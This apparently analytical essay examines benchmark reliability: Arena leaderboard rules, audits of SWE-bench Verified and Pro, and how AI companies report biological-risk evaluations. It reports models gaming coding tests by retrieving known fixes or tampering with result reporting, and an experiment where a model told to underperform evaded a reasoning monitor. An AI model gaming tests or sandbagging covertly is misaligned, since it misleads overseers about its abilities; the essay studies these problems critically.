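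Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), include neither requirement. Developers can still test several unreleased variants under code names, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want to release, so readers of the leaderboard can't see how many of a developer's variants scored below the one listed.

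Other rules have become stricter. Since September 2025, the Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed or whether the old ones stop counting. The Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had almost entirely stopped showing 205 models but had listed only 47 as retired.

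Under the rule most relevant to Llama 4, a developer whose model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

### Attempts, subsets and launch charts

Picking the best of several scores inflates results on other tests too. A developer that runs one model five times and publishes the best score introduces the same kind of bias as one that submits five identical copies to the Arena and publishes the highest score. Publishing the average of all five runs avoids this bias.

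Leaving out part of a test can also raise a score. OpenAI kept 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that solves 350 of those scores 73.4 percent, but it would score 70.0 percent on all 500 if it failed every omitted task, so the omission could add at most 3.4 points here. The risk is greater when a developer can look at many subsets before picking one. In November 2025 the Arena added eight leaderboards for different occupational fields. If a model were equally good in all eight and the errors were independent, its best result would be 1.4 standard errors too high on average.

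Launch announcements can also combine figures from different models. In the post Willison quoted, Al-Dahle credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited the experimental version's score of 1417 in the same sentence. A reader would assume that the price and the score belonged to the same model.

Charts that compare companies have a similar problem when each company used its own set-up. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark, but the gap doesn't prove that, because a better scaffold can legitimately raise a score by many points. He is right, though, that it is meaningless to rank OpenAI's figure against scores that other systems got with a different set-up. If charts listed the scaffold and the number of attempts next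 to each score, readers could see which scores are comparable.

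## SWE-bench Verified: a benchmark withdrawn after an audit

A chart that lists every model's scaffold and number of attempts can still mislead if the test is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create 18 months earlier, and asked other developers to do the same. Its reviewers had found that many of the tasks models tended to fail rejected correct answers, and that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation in July.

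### What the reviewers checked

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of 2,294 problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the original report and the code from before the fix, and its repair has to pass tests the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the unrepaired code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The projects' programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade anyone else's.

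OpenAI suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible, which would make models look weaker than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on the new one.

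The developers rated whether each report was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid repairs. They could mention other problems in a free-text field, but OpenAI didn't ask them to rate whether the tests would accept wrong repairs. Their review also couldn't deal with contamination, and OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen the tasks in training.

Even so, the same post called the 500 tasks "verified to be non-problematic". The benchmark's website says that reviewers checked that each task's tests were correct, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard says that engineers validated every task. The review had mainly addressed whether repairs that failed the tests were actually wrong, but a reader of these descriptions could reasonably conclude that any repair that passed was also right. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines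 an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model.

### 59.4 percent of what?

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem the engineers found.

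The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of those 138 tasks (59.4 percent). Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 it audited for being hard to pass, and tests that reject correct answers make a task harder to pass. Such tests are probably much rarer among the 362, since o3 could solve those tasks reliably. But o3's success is no evidence that the tests for those tasks would catch an incorrect fix.

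If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible to solve without knowing or guessing the hidden requirements, a model that did neither could score at most 83.6 percent. This limit is approximate because OpenAI judged the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may have been solvable. The best score was already within three points of the limit, so a further gain of a few points could have come from better guesses about the tests instead of better programming.

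### A correct repair that fails and a wrong one that passes

One flawed task concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in code that mark what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declared a variable `a` as text, the user wanted the diagram to show that.

The project's programmers fixed this with a new function called `get_annotation`. A model could write the same logic but call its function `read_type_hint`, and the diagrams would come out right. But the hidden test file starts by importing `get_annotation`, which wouldn't exist in the model's code, so the file would stop with an error before any of its tests ran. The benchmark would record a failure, although the task description never mentions `get_annotation`.

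A task from SymPy, an algebra library, shows the opposite error. SymPy lets users create points on a plane and is supposed to reject imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it treated every coordinate as imaginary and so rejected ordinary points too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that an AI tool called CodeStory made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off.

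| Point created with evaluation off | Original code | Human fix | CodeStory's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), which is valid | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| (*i*, 1), which is invalid | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

CodeStory's repair fixed the reported symptom but introduced a new fault. It passed because the benchmark's tests didn't catch the error in the second row.

Wang and colleagues examined the passing repairs of three AI tools to find out how common such errors were. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmers changed for their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8 percent of the passing repairs failed. They also generated new tests and found that 29.6 percent of the passing repairs behaved differently from the human fix. A different repair can still be valid, so they inspected 77 of the differing repairs by hand and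 judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong. They estimate that undetected errors raised the three tools' scores by about 6 points.

Even a working repair may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the passing repairs. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat this as a basic limit on their ability, but it warns that a simple reading of the scores can make agents seem more useful than they are.

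### What the models remembered

OpenAI first noticed contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting might have been introduced around Django 4.1. If prior knowledge of this kind explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score.

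To look for contamination in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to reproduce the corrected code, including the line numbers.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. A model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the exposure added. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training is plausible but goes beyond the published evidence.

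### The successor's faults

SWE-bench Pro, developed by Scale AI, has 731 public tasks that typically require longer and more complex changes. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then also audited it and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and that the engineers found 249. These are 27.4 and 34.1 percent of all 731 tasks. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified, as a share of all its tasks, is 16.4 percent, not 59.4.

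If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement, remembered the fix, or looked it up.

Naman Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own AI model, Composer. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Most of these copied it from the public web, and some from the project's stored history, which still included the later fix in Cursor's copies of the test.

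Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and reran the test. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent and Composer 2.5 from 74.7 to 54.0, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 would have dropped to about 32 percent if it had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose solutions it looked up, so it evidently could have solved most of them unaided. Cursor has an interest in finding fault with public benchmarks because it promotes a private one, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study.

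Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The problem extends beyond coding tests based on past bugs. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that an AI agent could pass several agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

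### What a repaired benchmark measures

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. They changed or removed 66 percent of the original tasks, but not necessarily all of these had been giving wrong grades. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading software or its environment, often just to stop it running unnecessary tests.

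They also blocked some ways of passing without repairing the code. In the old set-up, a script that fixed nothing could get full marks by tampering with the program that reported the test results. The new version tests each repair in a fresh copy of the environment, and agents have no internet access while they work.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, now solves 99.4 percent of the tasks. Part of the rise in scores comes from clearer instructions. In one task, the old tests required an application's name to appear as "Sample", without the ending ".app", but the instructions left this out and every model failed. Once the instructions included it, all five systems in the comparison passed. To check each such change, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to write a passing fix from the new instructions alone.

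That makes the grading fairer but the work less realistic, because programmers often have to work out such details themselves. A score on V2 is therefore better evidence that a model can follow precise instructions than that it can handle a user's vague complaint.

The tests can still miss errors. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had an AI model try to write wrong repairs that would pass, and found at least one for 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. The share of passing repairs that are wrong in normal use may be different, since models don't normally try to write bad ones. But models can also produce them without being told to. *TestJack* (2026) describes a bug in the Open Library website that could lose a reader's notes when moving them between book records. The test checked only one conflicting pair of notes, and an incomplete repair passed. *TestJack*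 does not claim that the model was trying to cheat.

Blocking the internet during a test does not remove what a model learned in training. All the public fixes are older than the models tested, so some of the 99.4 percent may still come from memory.

### When the audit is wrong

Audits can also produce misleading numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own attempted audit of five safety benchmarks. They changed the wording or content of questions and measured whether two small models' scores changed when they should. They describe five kinds of failure.

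| What can go wrong | Example from their audit |
|---|---|
| A change to the question never reaches the model | They relabelled the answer options, but on two benchmarks the scoring program ignored the new labels every time. |
| Software misreads the answers | It recognised only 44 percent of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness and counted the rest as wrong. |
| The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | A model appeared 99 percent fair because the program had marked the stereotyped sentences as correct. |
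| The error bars ignore pairing | An early analysis treated the original and altered versions of a question as unrelated, which distorted the uncertainty. |
| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | On one bias test, a fair model's answers should stay the same when the demographic group changes, but their measure could make that look like a fault in the test. |

While fixing one scoring bug, they introduced another, which they noticed only when they inspected the individual results. The study shows that an audit can report believable numbers while its software is broken. It is a single case with two small models, and OpenAI's audits used a different method, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's figures are wrong.

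Audits of coding tests have also contained errors. Rajan asked an AI model to write wrong repairs for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it seemed to produce ones that passed the tests on 14. On three of those, the only repairs that passed were in fact the correct fix. An AI judge then assessed whether new tests would block the wrong repairs, and it was wrong in 38 percent of the cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. In the audit for V2, engineers rejected the complaints against 45 of the 200 tasks that the initial checks had flagged.

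The result also depends on the auditor. Using the same tests, Rajan found confirmed wrong repairs for 22.4 percent of the 49 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and for an average of 57.8 percent with the stronger Sonnet 5.5. A report of the share of faulty tasks should therefore name the auditor and method, just as a report of a benchmark score should name the scaffold.

### Can rankings survive bad scores?

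Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He argues that rankings can be right even when absolute scores are wrong. For example, if a flaw lowers every model's score by about ten points, the best model still ranks first.

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of test images by following the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

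Coding benchmarks give more mixed support. Jain also reports scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages, for 18 combinations of model and effort setting, covering six models. When Cursor restricted access to the fixes, the top seven kept their order, except that fourth and fifth swapped places. The rank correlation across all 18 was 0.76, where 1 would mean an unchanged order.

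However, the top seven were all versions of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Among the other eleven, whose original scores were within about four points of one another, the correlation was roughly zero. The original ranking was therefore a good guide to the leaders but didn't help in choosing among the rest. For example, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth.

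Correcting for weak tests also changes some leaderboard positions. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 169 repairs that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly counted as passing. Removing them led to 11 ranking changes, affected about a quarter of the leaderboard's entries, and left the first and second entries tied.

Rankings seem to stay accurate when a flaw affects all models about equally and the gaps between them are large. Copying doesn't affect all models equally, because some look up answers far more than others. A buyer also can't use a ranking to judge whether even the best model is good enough for a job, or a regulator to judge whether the weakest one is safe, because those decisions depend on the absolute level of performance.

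### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would show how reviewers checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, how they checked for leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

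The second score would have been especially useful for SWE-bench Verified. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the findings of both its audits but not its verdict on each task. Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks, a score of 80 percent. If 20 of the solved tasks were among the 82 flawed ones, the model solved 91 percent of the remaining 418, but if 60 were, it solved 81 percent. Without the list of flawed tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

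But an audit trail doesn't guarantee a good audit. In 2024, OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for every task they examined, the instructions they followed, and a warning about contamination. Flawed tasks still remained in the benchmark for 18 months, and companies kept advertising the scores. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of their own mistakes, listing each wrong number and how much the correction changed it, so that readers can judge the audit itself.

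A public list of the hidden requirements would help future models pass the tests, whether they found it during a test or learned it in training. For benchmarks still in use, it would therefore be safer to publish the number of faults of each kind and give the details only to independent auditors. Whoever chooses the cleaner subset also has to do so before seeing how models score on it, to prevent cherry-picking.

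Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks for V2, about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A large company can manage that, but it would be harder for a small academic team, which might have to audit a random sample and report how many faults it found.

On balance, the proposal is worth adopting, mainly because it would let specialists recalculate scores and challenge an audit's findings. Most buyers will never open the file, so the audit's main finding also needs to appear next to the score. Epoch AI already does a simple version of this by labelling SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

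## Biological-risk evaluations in company model reports

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 after concluding that it wasn't quite able to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. This was a rule-out claim, a statement that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability. In September 2026, the company instead decided to treat its new GPT-6 Astra as if it could give such help, and to rely on safeguards to prevent it. A mistaken rule-out claim could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too little protection, which is more serious than the money a buyer loses by relying on a faulty coding benchmark.

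### From a low score to a claim of safety

The argument starts with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and what currently stops them. A common threat model concerns people with little scientific training who lack practical laboratory skills. The developer picks a test of something these people would need from an AI model, such as working out why an experiment failed, and sets a threshold, often based on human experts' scores. If the AI model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that it couldn't supply the missing skill.

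A low score suggests that a model can't do the real task only if the test is easier than that task. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates average 60 percent. Choosing an answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through an experiment, so a model that scores below 60 percent probably couldn't guide anyone. A higher score would show much less, because a model can choose the right answers and still be a poor guide.

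The argument also holds only if the low score reflects the best the model can do. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate rose from 5 to 100 percent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low scores weren't evidence of that.

Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is in biology tests. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is rarely published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.3 percent, well below the experts' 80 percent. But the model declined to answer many of the questions fully, and its score rises to 90 percent if those are counted as correct. A reader who saw only the lower score might have ruled out an ability that the model has.

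OpenAI later released a version that allows a nearly direct check of how much refusals lowered Astra's score. GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved biology organisations can use, has the same weights (the numbers set during training) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Rosalind scored 78.3 percent on the same test, or 85 percent with its remaining refusals counted as correct. Most of Astra's shortfall therefore came from refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The experts' 80 percent lies between Rosalind's two figures, so it is unclear whether the underlying model matches the experts.

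### What STREAM asks for

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues, from organisations including METR and SecureBio, wrote it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. SecureBio is a nonprofit that builds tests of this kind.

| Group | What the report should explain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What danger the test relates to, which scores would rule a capability in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
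| Test construction, grading and scoring | How many questions there are, who wrote the answers, and how people or software graded the responses |
| Model elicitation | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they got the model's best performance |
| Model performance | The average or best score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How well people did, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
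| Results interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how soon it expects models to improve, how long staff had to study the results, and who disagreed |

The developer should say whether it tested the exact model version it released. If it tested only an earlier one, it should estimate how much the released version differs, since early versions are often weaker. It should also say which safeguards were on during testing, because results with safeguards show what an ordinary user would get, and turning them off shows what someone who defeated them could get.

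The minimum for elicitation is a list of methods covering the prompts, tools, scaffold and how testers sampled answers. Full credit also requires settings such as temperature, limits on time or length, and detail about the prompts. A developer should separately report how hard it tried to get around the model's safeguards, for example in hours of work. A reader couldn't judge from the phrase "custom fine-tuning" alone whether an attacker could do better.

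Every score needs a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty, along with the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues also expect the best run to be informative. In one of their examples, a model averages 47.3 percent but reaches 68.8 percent in one run. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the best score may matter more than the average, because one dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm.

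For a human baseline, the report should give the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and the time, tools and rewards they had. Experts who are rushed or have no reason to try will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The developer should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it recorded this before testing. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a company tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one being that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Without such a record, a company that gets an unwelcome score can decide afterwards that the test was too easy to matter. A company with a record may still change its interpretation, but it has to say so.

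A grader gives one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum, and zero otherwise. The grade covers only the reporting, so a company that clearly describes a bad test and draws the wrong conclusion from it could still get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. A high grade means an expert reader has enough information to find any flaws.

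The first version of STREAM also leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, which may both provide stronger evidence than benchmarks. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. All three reports predate the standard. The researchers chose them from the most detailed reports available, so typical reporting was probably worse.

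For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded the reporting independently, though only one initially graded Gemini's. All three then discussed the grades and voted on the few disagreements they couldn't resolve. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. The three had helped write STREAM. They accept that other people could reasonably grade the same reports differently.

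Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. These totals combine the best example of each practice, so they overstate how well each individual report did. For any one benchmark, the Claude 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another.

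| Report | Useful details | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Expert scores on a virology test, and a clear account of how OpenAI had made a different test harder | Confidence intervals for the virology test, and the likely effect of using an easier answer format |
| Claude 4 | Expert scores on the virology test, and thresholds for individual benchmarks | Confidence intervals for the virology test, an example from a private 33-question test, and how the thresholds combined into a decision |
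| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Confidence intervals for the virology test, and scores for earlier Gemini models | Expert scores |

None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would have overturned the company's conclusion.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the six comparisons, the virology test, is unfair to the experts because they had to identify every correct statement, while Gemini only had to pick one answer.

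OpenAI had used the same easier format for o3, which scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier format had not shown this improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio's recommended format came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it, but it could have warned readers that the choice of format might affect the comparison.

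Many of these gaps would have been easy to fill. The papers that introduced the benchmarks often gave the number of questions and the experts' scores, which a company could have copied into its report in a sentence or two.

### Why strong scores were supposed to mean safety

The companies didn't explain why they thought such strong scores were compatible with safety. This was the most important step, and even complete descriptions of the tests would have left it out. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability requires scores below a threshold, so these results couldn't show that. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices but didn't explain why they couldn't already do so.

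Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't yet help people reliably through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Because Google gave no human comparison, readers couldn't tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert or that even an expert-level model would be safe. Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities but ruled them out for the smaller Sonnet 4. It gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusions. Anthropic had said of an earlier model that one of its biology tests was too easy to rule anything out, but it didn't mention this when it used the test again.

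The companies may still have been right that their models were safe. A model can answer questions like an expert without helping someone who has never worked in a laboratory very much, and the companies may have had evidence from red teaming that they couldn't publish. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of applying fixed cut-offs. But if no score on the published tests could have shown that a model was dangerous, those tests couldn't show that it was safe, and the companies should have said what evidence could.

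Anthropic has since defended its judgement of its older models. In September 2026, it said models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 hadn't been capable enough to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research, according to *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* in The Indian Express. This doesn't answer the objection, because the 2025 tests were largely about whether a model could help people without those skills.

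### Assuming the capability

OpenAI's safety policy lets the company act without settling that question. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical for models that could create new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release. In the system card for *GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would treat the reasoning version of that model as High for biology and chemistry, as it had already done with its ChatGPT agent.

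It did the same with GPT-6 Astra, whose scores on three of the four High-level tests appear below. A refusal can count as wrong, count as right, or be left out of the score. The middle column of scores is calculated from the other two, assuming that refusals earned no credit in the lower score.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
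| Errors in laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Unpublished know-how (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

The model also exceeded the threshold on the fourth test. OpenAI therefore treats it as High as a precaution, though it says studies of people doing real laboratory work might change this conclusion. The precaution is sensible because the results were mixed, and a company that wanted to avoid the High rating could have pointed to the second test, on which the model fell short of the experts however the company counted refusals.

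The card is also more informative than the o3 report. OpenAI used the harder format for the virology test, gave a threshold for each test in the table, and showed how much refusals mattered. It also described the experts. The virology threshold comes from 36 specialists, and the one for laboratory procedures from 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI set both of these thresholds at about the score that only the top fifth of each group exceeded. In a group of 19, that is about four people, so a different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

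OpenAI still claims to rule out the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat or do all the necessary work without human help. Astra was below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it doesn't need to treat the model as Critical. The company had just retired two of its three old tests and added three new ones, though it published the retired tests' results one last time. Replacing weak tests is reasonable, but it becomes more important to know whether a developer set its new thresholds before seeing the scores.

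OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound on what the model can do, and one of its experiments gives another reason for caution. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly, and a model that can recognise a test could identify when to do so. The experiment isn't evidence that Astra underperformed on the Critical tests, where nobody told it to.

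OpenAI again rated biology as High in its November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi, whose review quotes this rating, doubts that the model has reached Critical but isn't confident that it hasn't. The report also introduced exploratory tests, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length. In one test, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Using unpublished results greatly reduces the risk of contamination, but 21 is a very small sample. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, a score near 50 percent would have an error bar of about 21 points either way.

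Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 combined the same two approaches, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. The company assumed that Opus 5 had crossed every threshold it treated earlier models as having crossed. For higher thresholds, it reasoned that Opus 5 was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which hadn't crossed them. That argument depends on how good the evidence about Mythos 5 is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons can hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level, since each new model may be only slightly better than the last. Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology.

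OpenAI and Anthropic now assume that their leading models may have capabilities they once tried to rule out, and they claim to rule out only more extreme ones. For the capabilities they assume, their case for safety depends on safeguards. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both companies and Google DeepMind vet users who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. Assuming the capabilities and using safeguards is safer than relying on a doubtful rule-out claim, but readers can't tell from a High rating whether a model has barely reached the threshold or is far beyond it.

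### An outside assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. On knowledge tests, the newer version beat every expert it was compared with except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio judged that the model's refusals would probably limit how much it could help novices, but that its potential to help experts plan sophisticated work was still a serious concern.

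SecureBio was unusually open about what its assessment couldn't establish. The model refused so often on a set of multi-step computer tasks in biology that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability. SecureBio also hadn't systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. A company could have presented the same poor results on the multi-step tasks as reassuring.

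SecureBio also found that the model sometimes declined a request and offered a safer alternative, but then gave information that partly answered the original question. Counting these responses as refusals would overstate how well the safeguards work.

SecureBio reports a virology score of 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3. An error bar that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs of the same 322 questions. As an estimate of performance on virology questions in general, the score would have a standard error of between two and three percentage points. Many of the human experts also answered only some of the questions, so claims that a model beat all the experts are less precise than they sound.

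Outside testers can also make set-up mistakes. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on very difficult biology questions, and OpenAI published a score of 61.6 percent. Infobae reports that OpenAI later corrected the score to 59.2 percent because Astra could search the web and the comparison models could not. Full reporting of the elicitation would have let readers spot the mismatch themselves.

### Testing the safeguards

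Once a company assumes that its model is dangerous, readers need to know how well the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the measured refusal rate can depend on the version tested. SecureBio asked the model for help getting around a safety check used in biology. With separate filters switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all.

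Versions with full safeguards refused every request, so a report that covered only those versions would have shown no problem. The failure still mattered because someone might defeat the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. Even a perfect refusal rate only puts an upper limit on how often the model fails on requests like those in the test.

Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of how often models refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones. Results for most models were stable between early October and early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. Anyone relying on that model's launch report would have had an outdated picture of its behavior, although the change might have been an improvement,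 since it made the model more useful to legitimate scientists.

### What needs to stay secret

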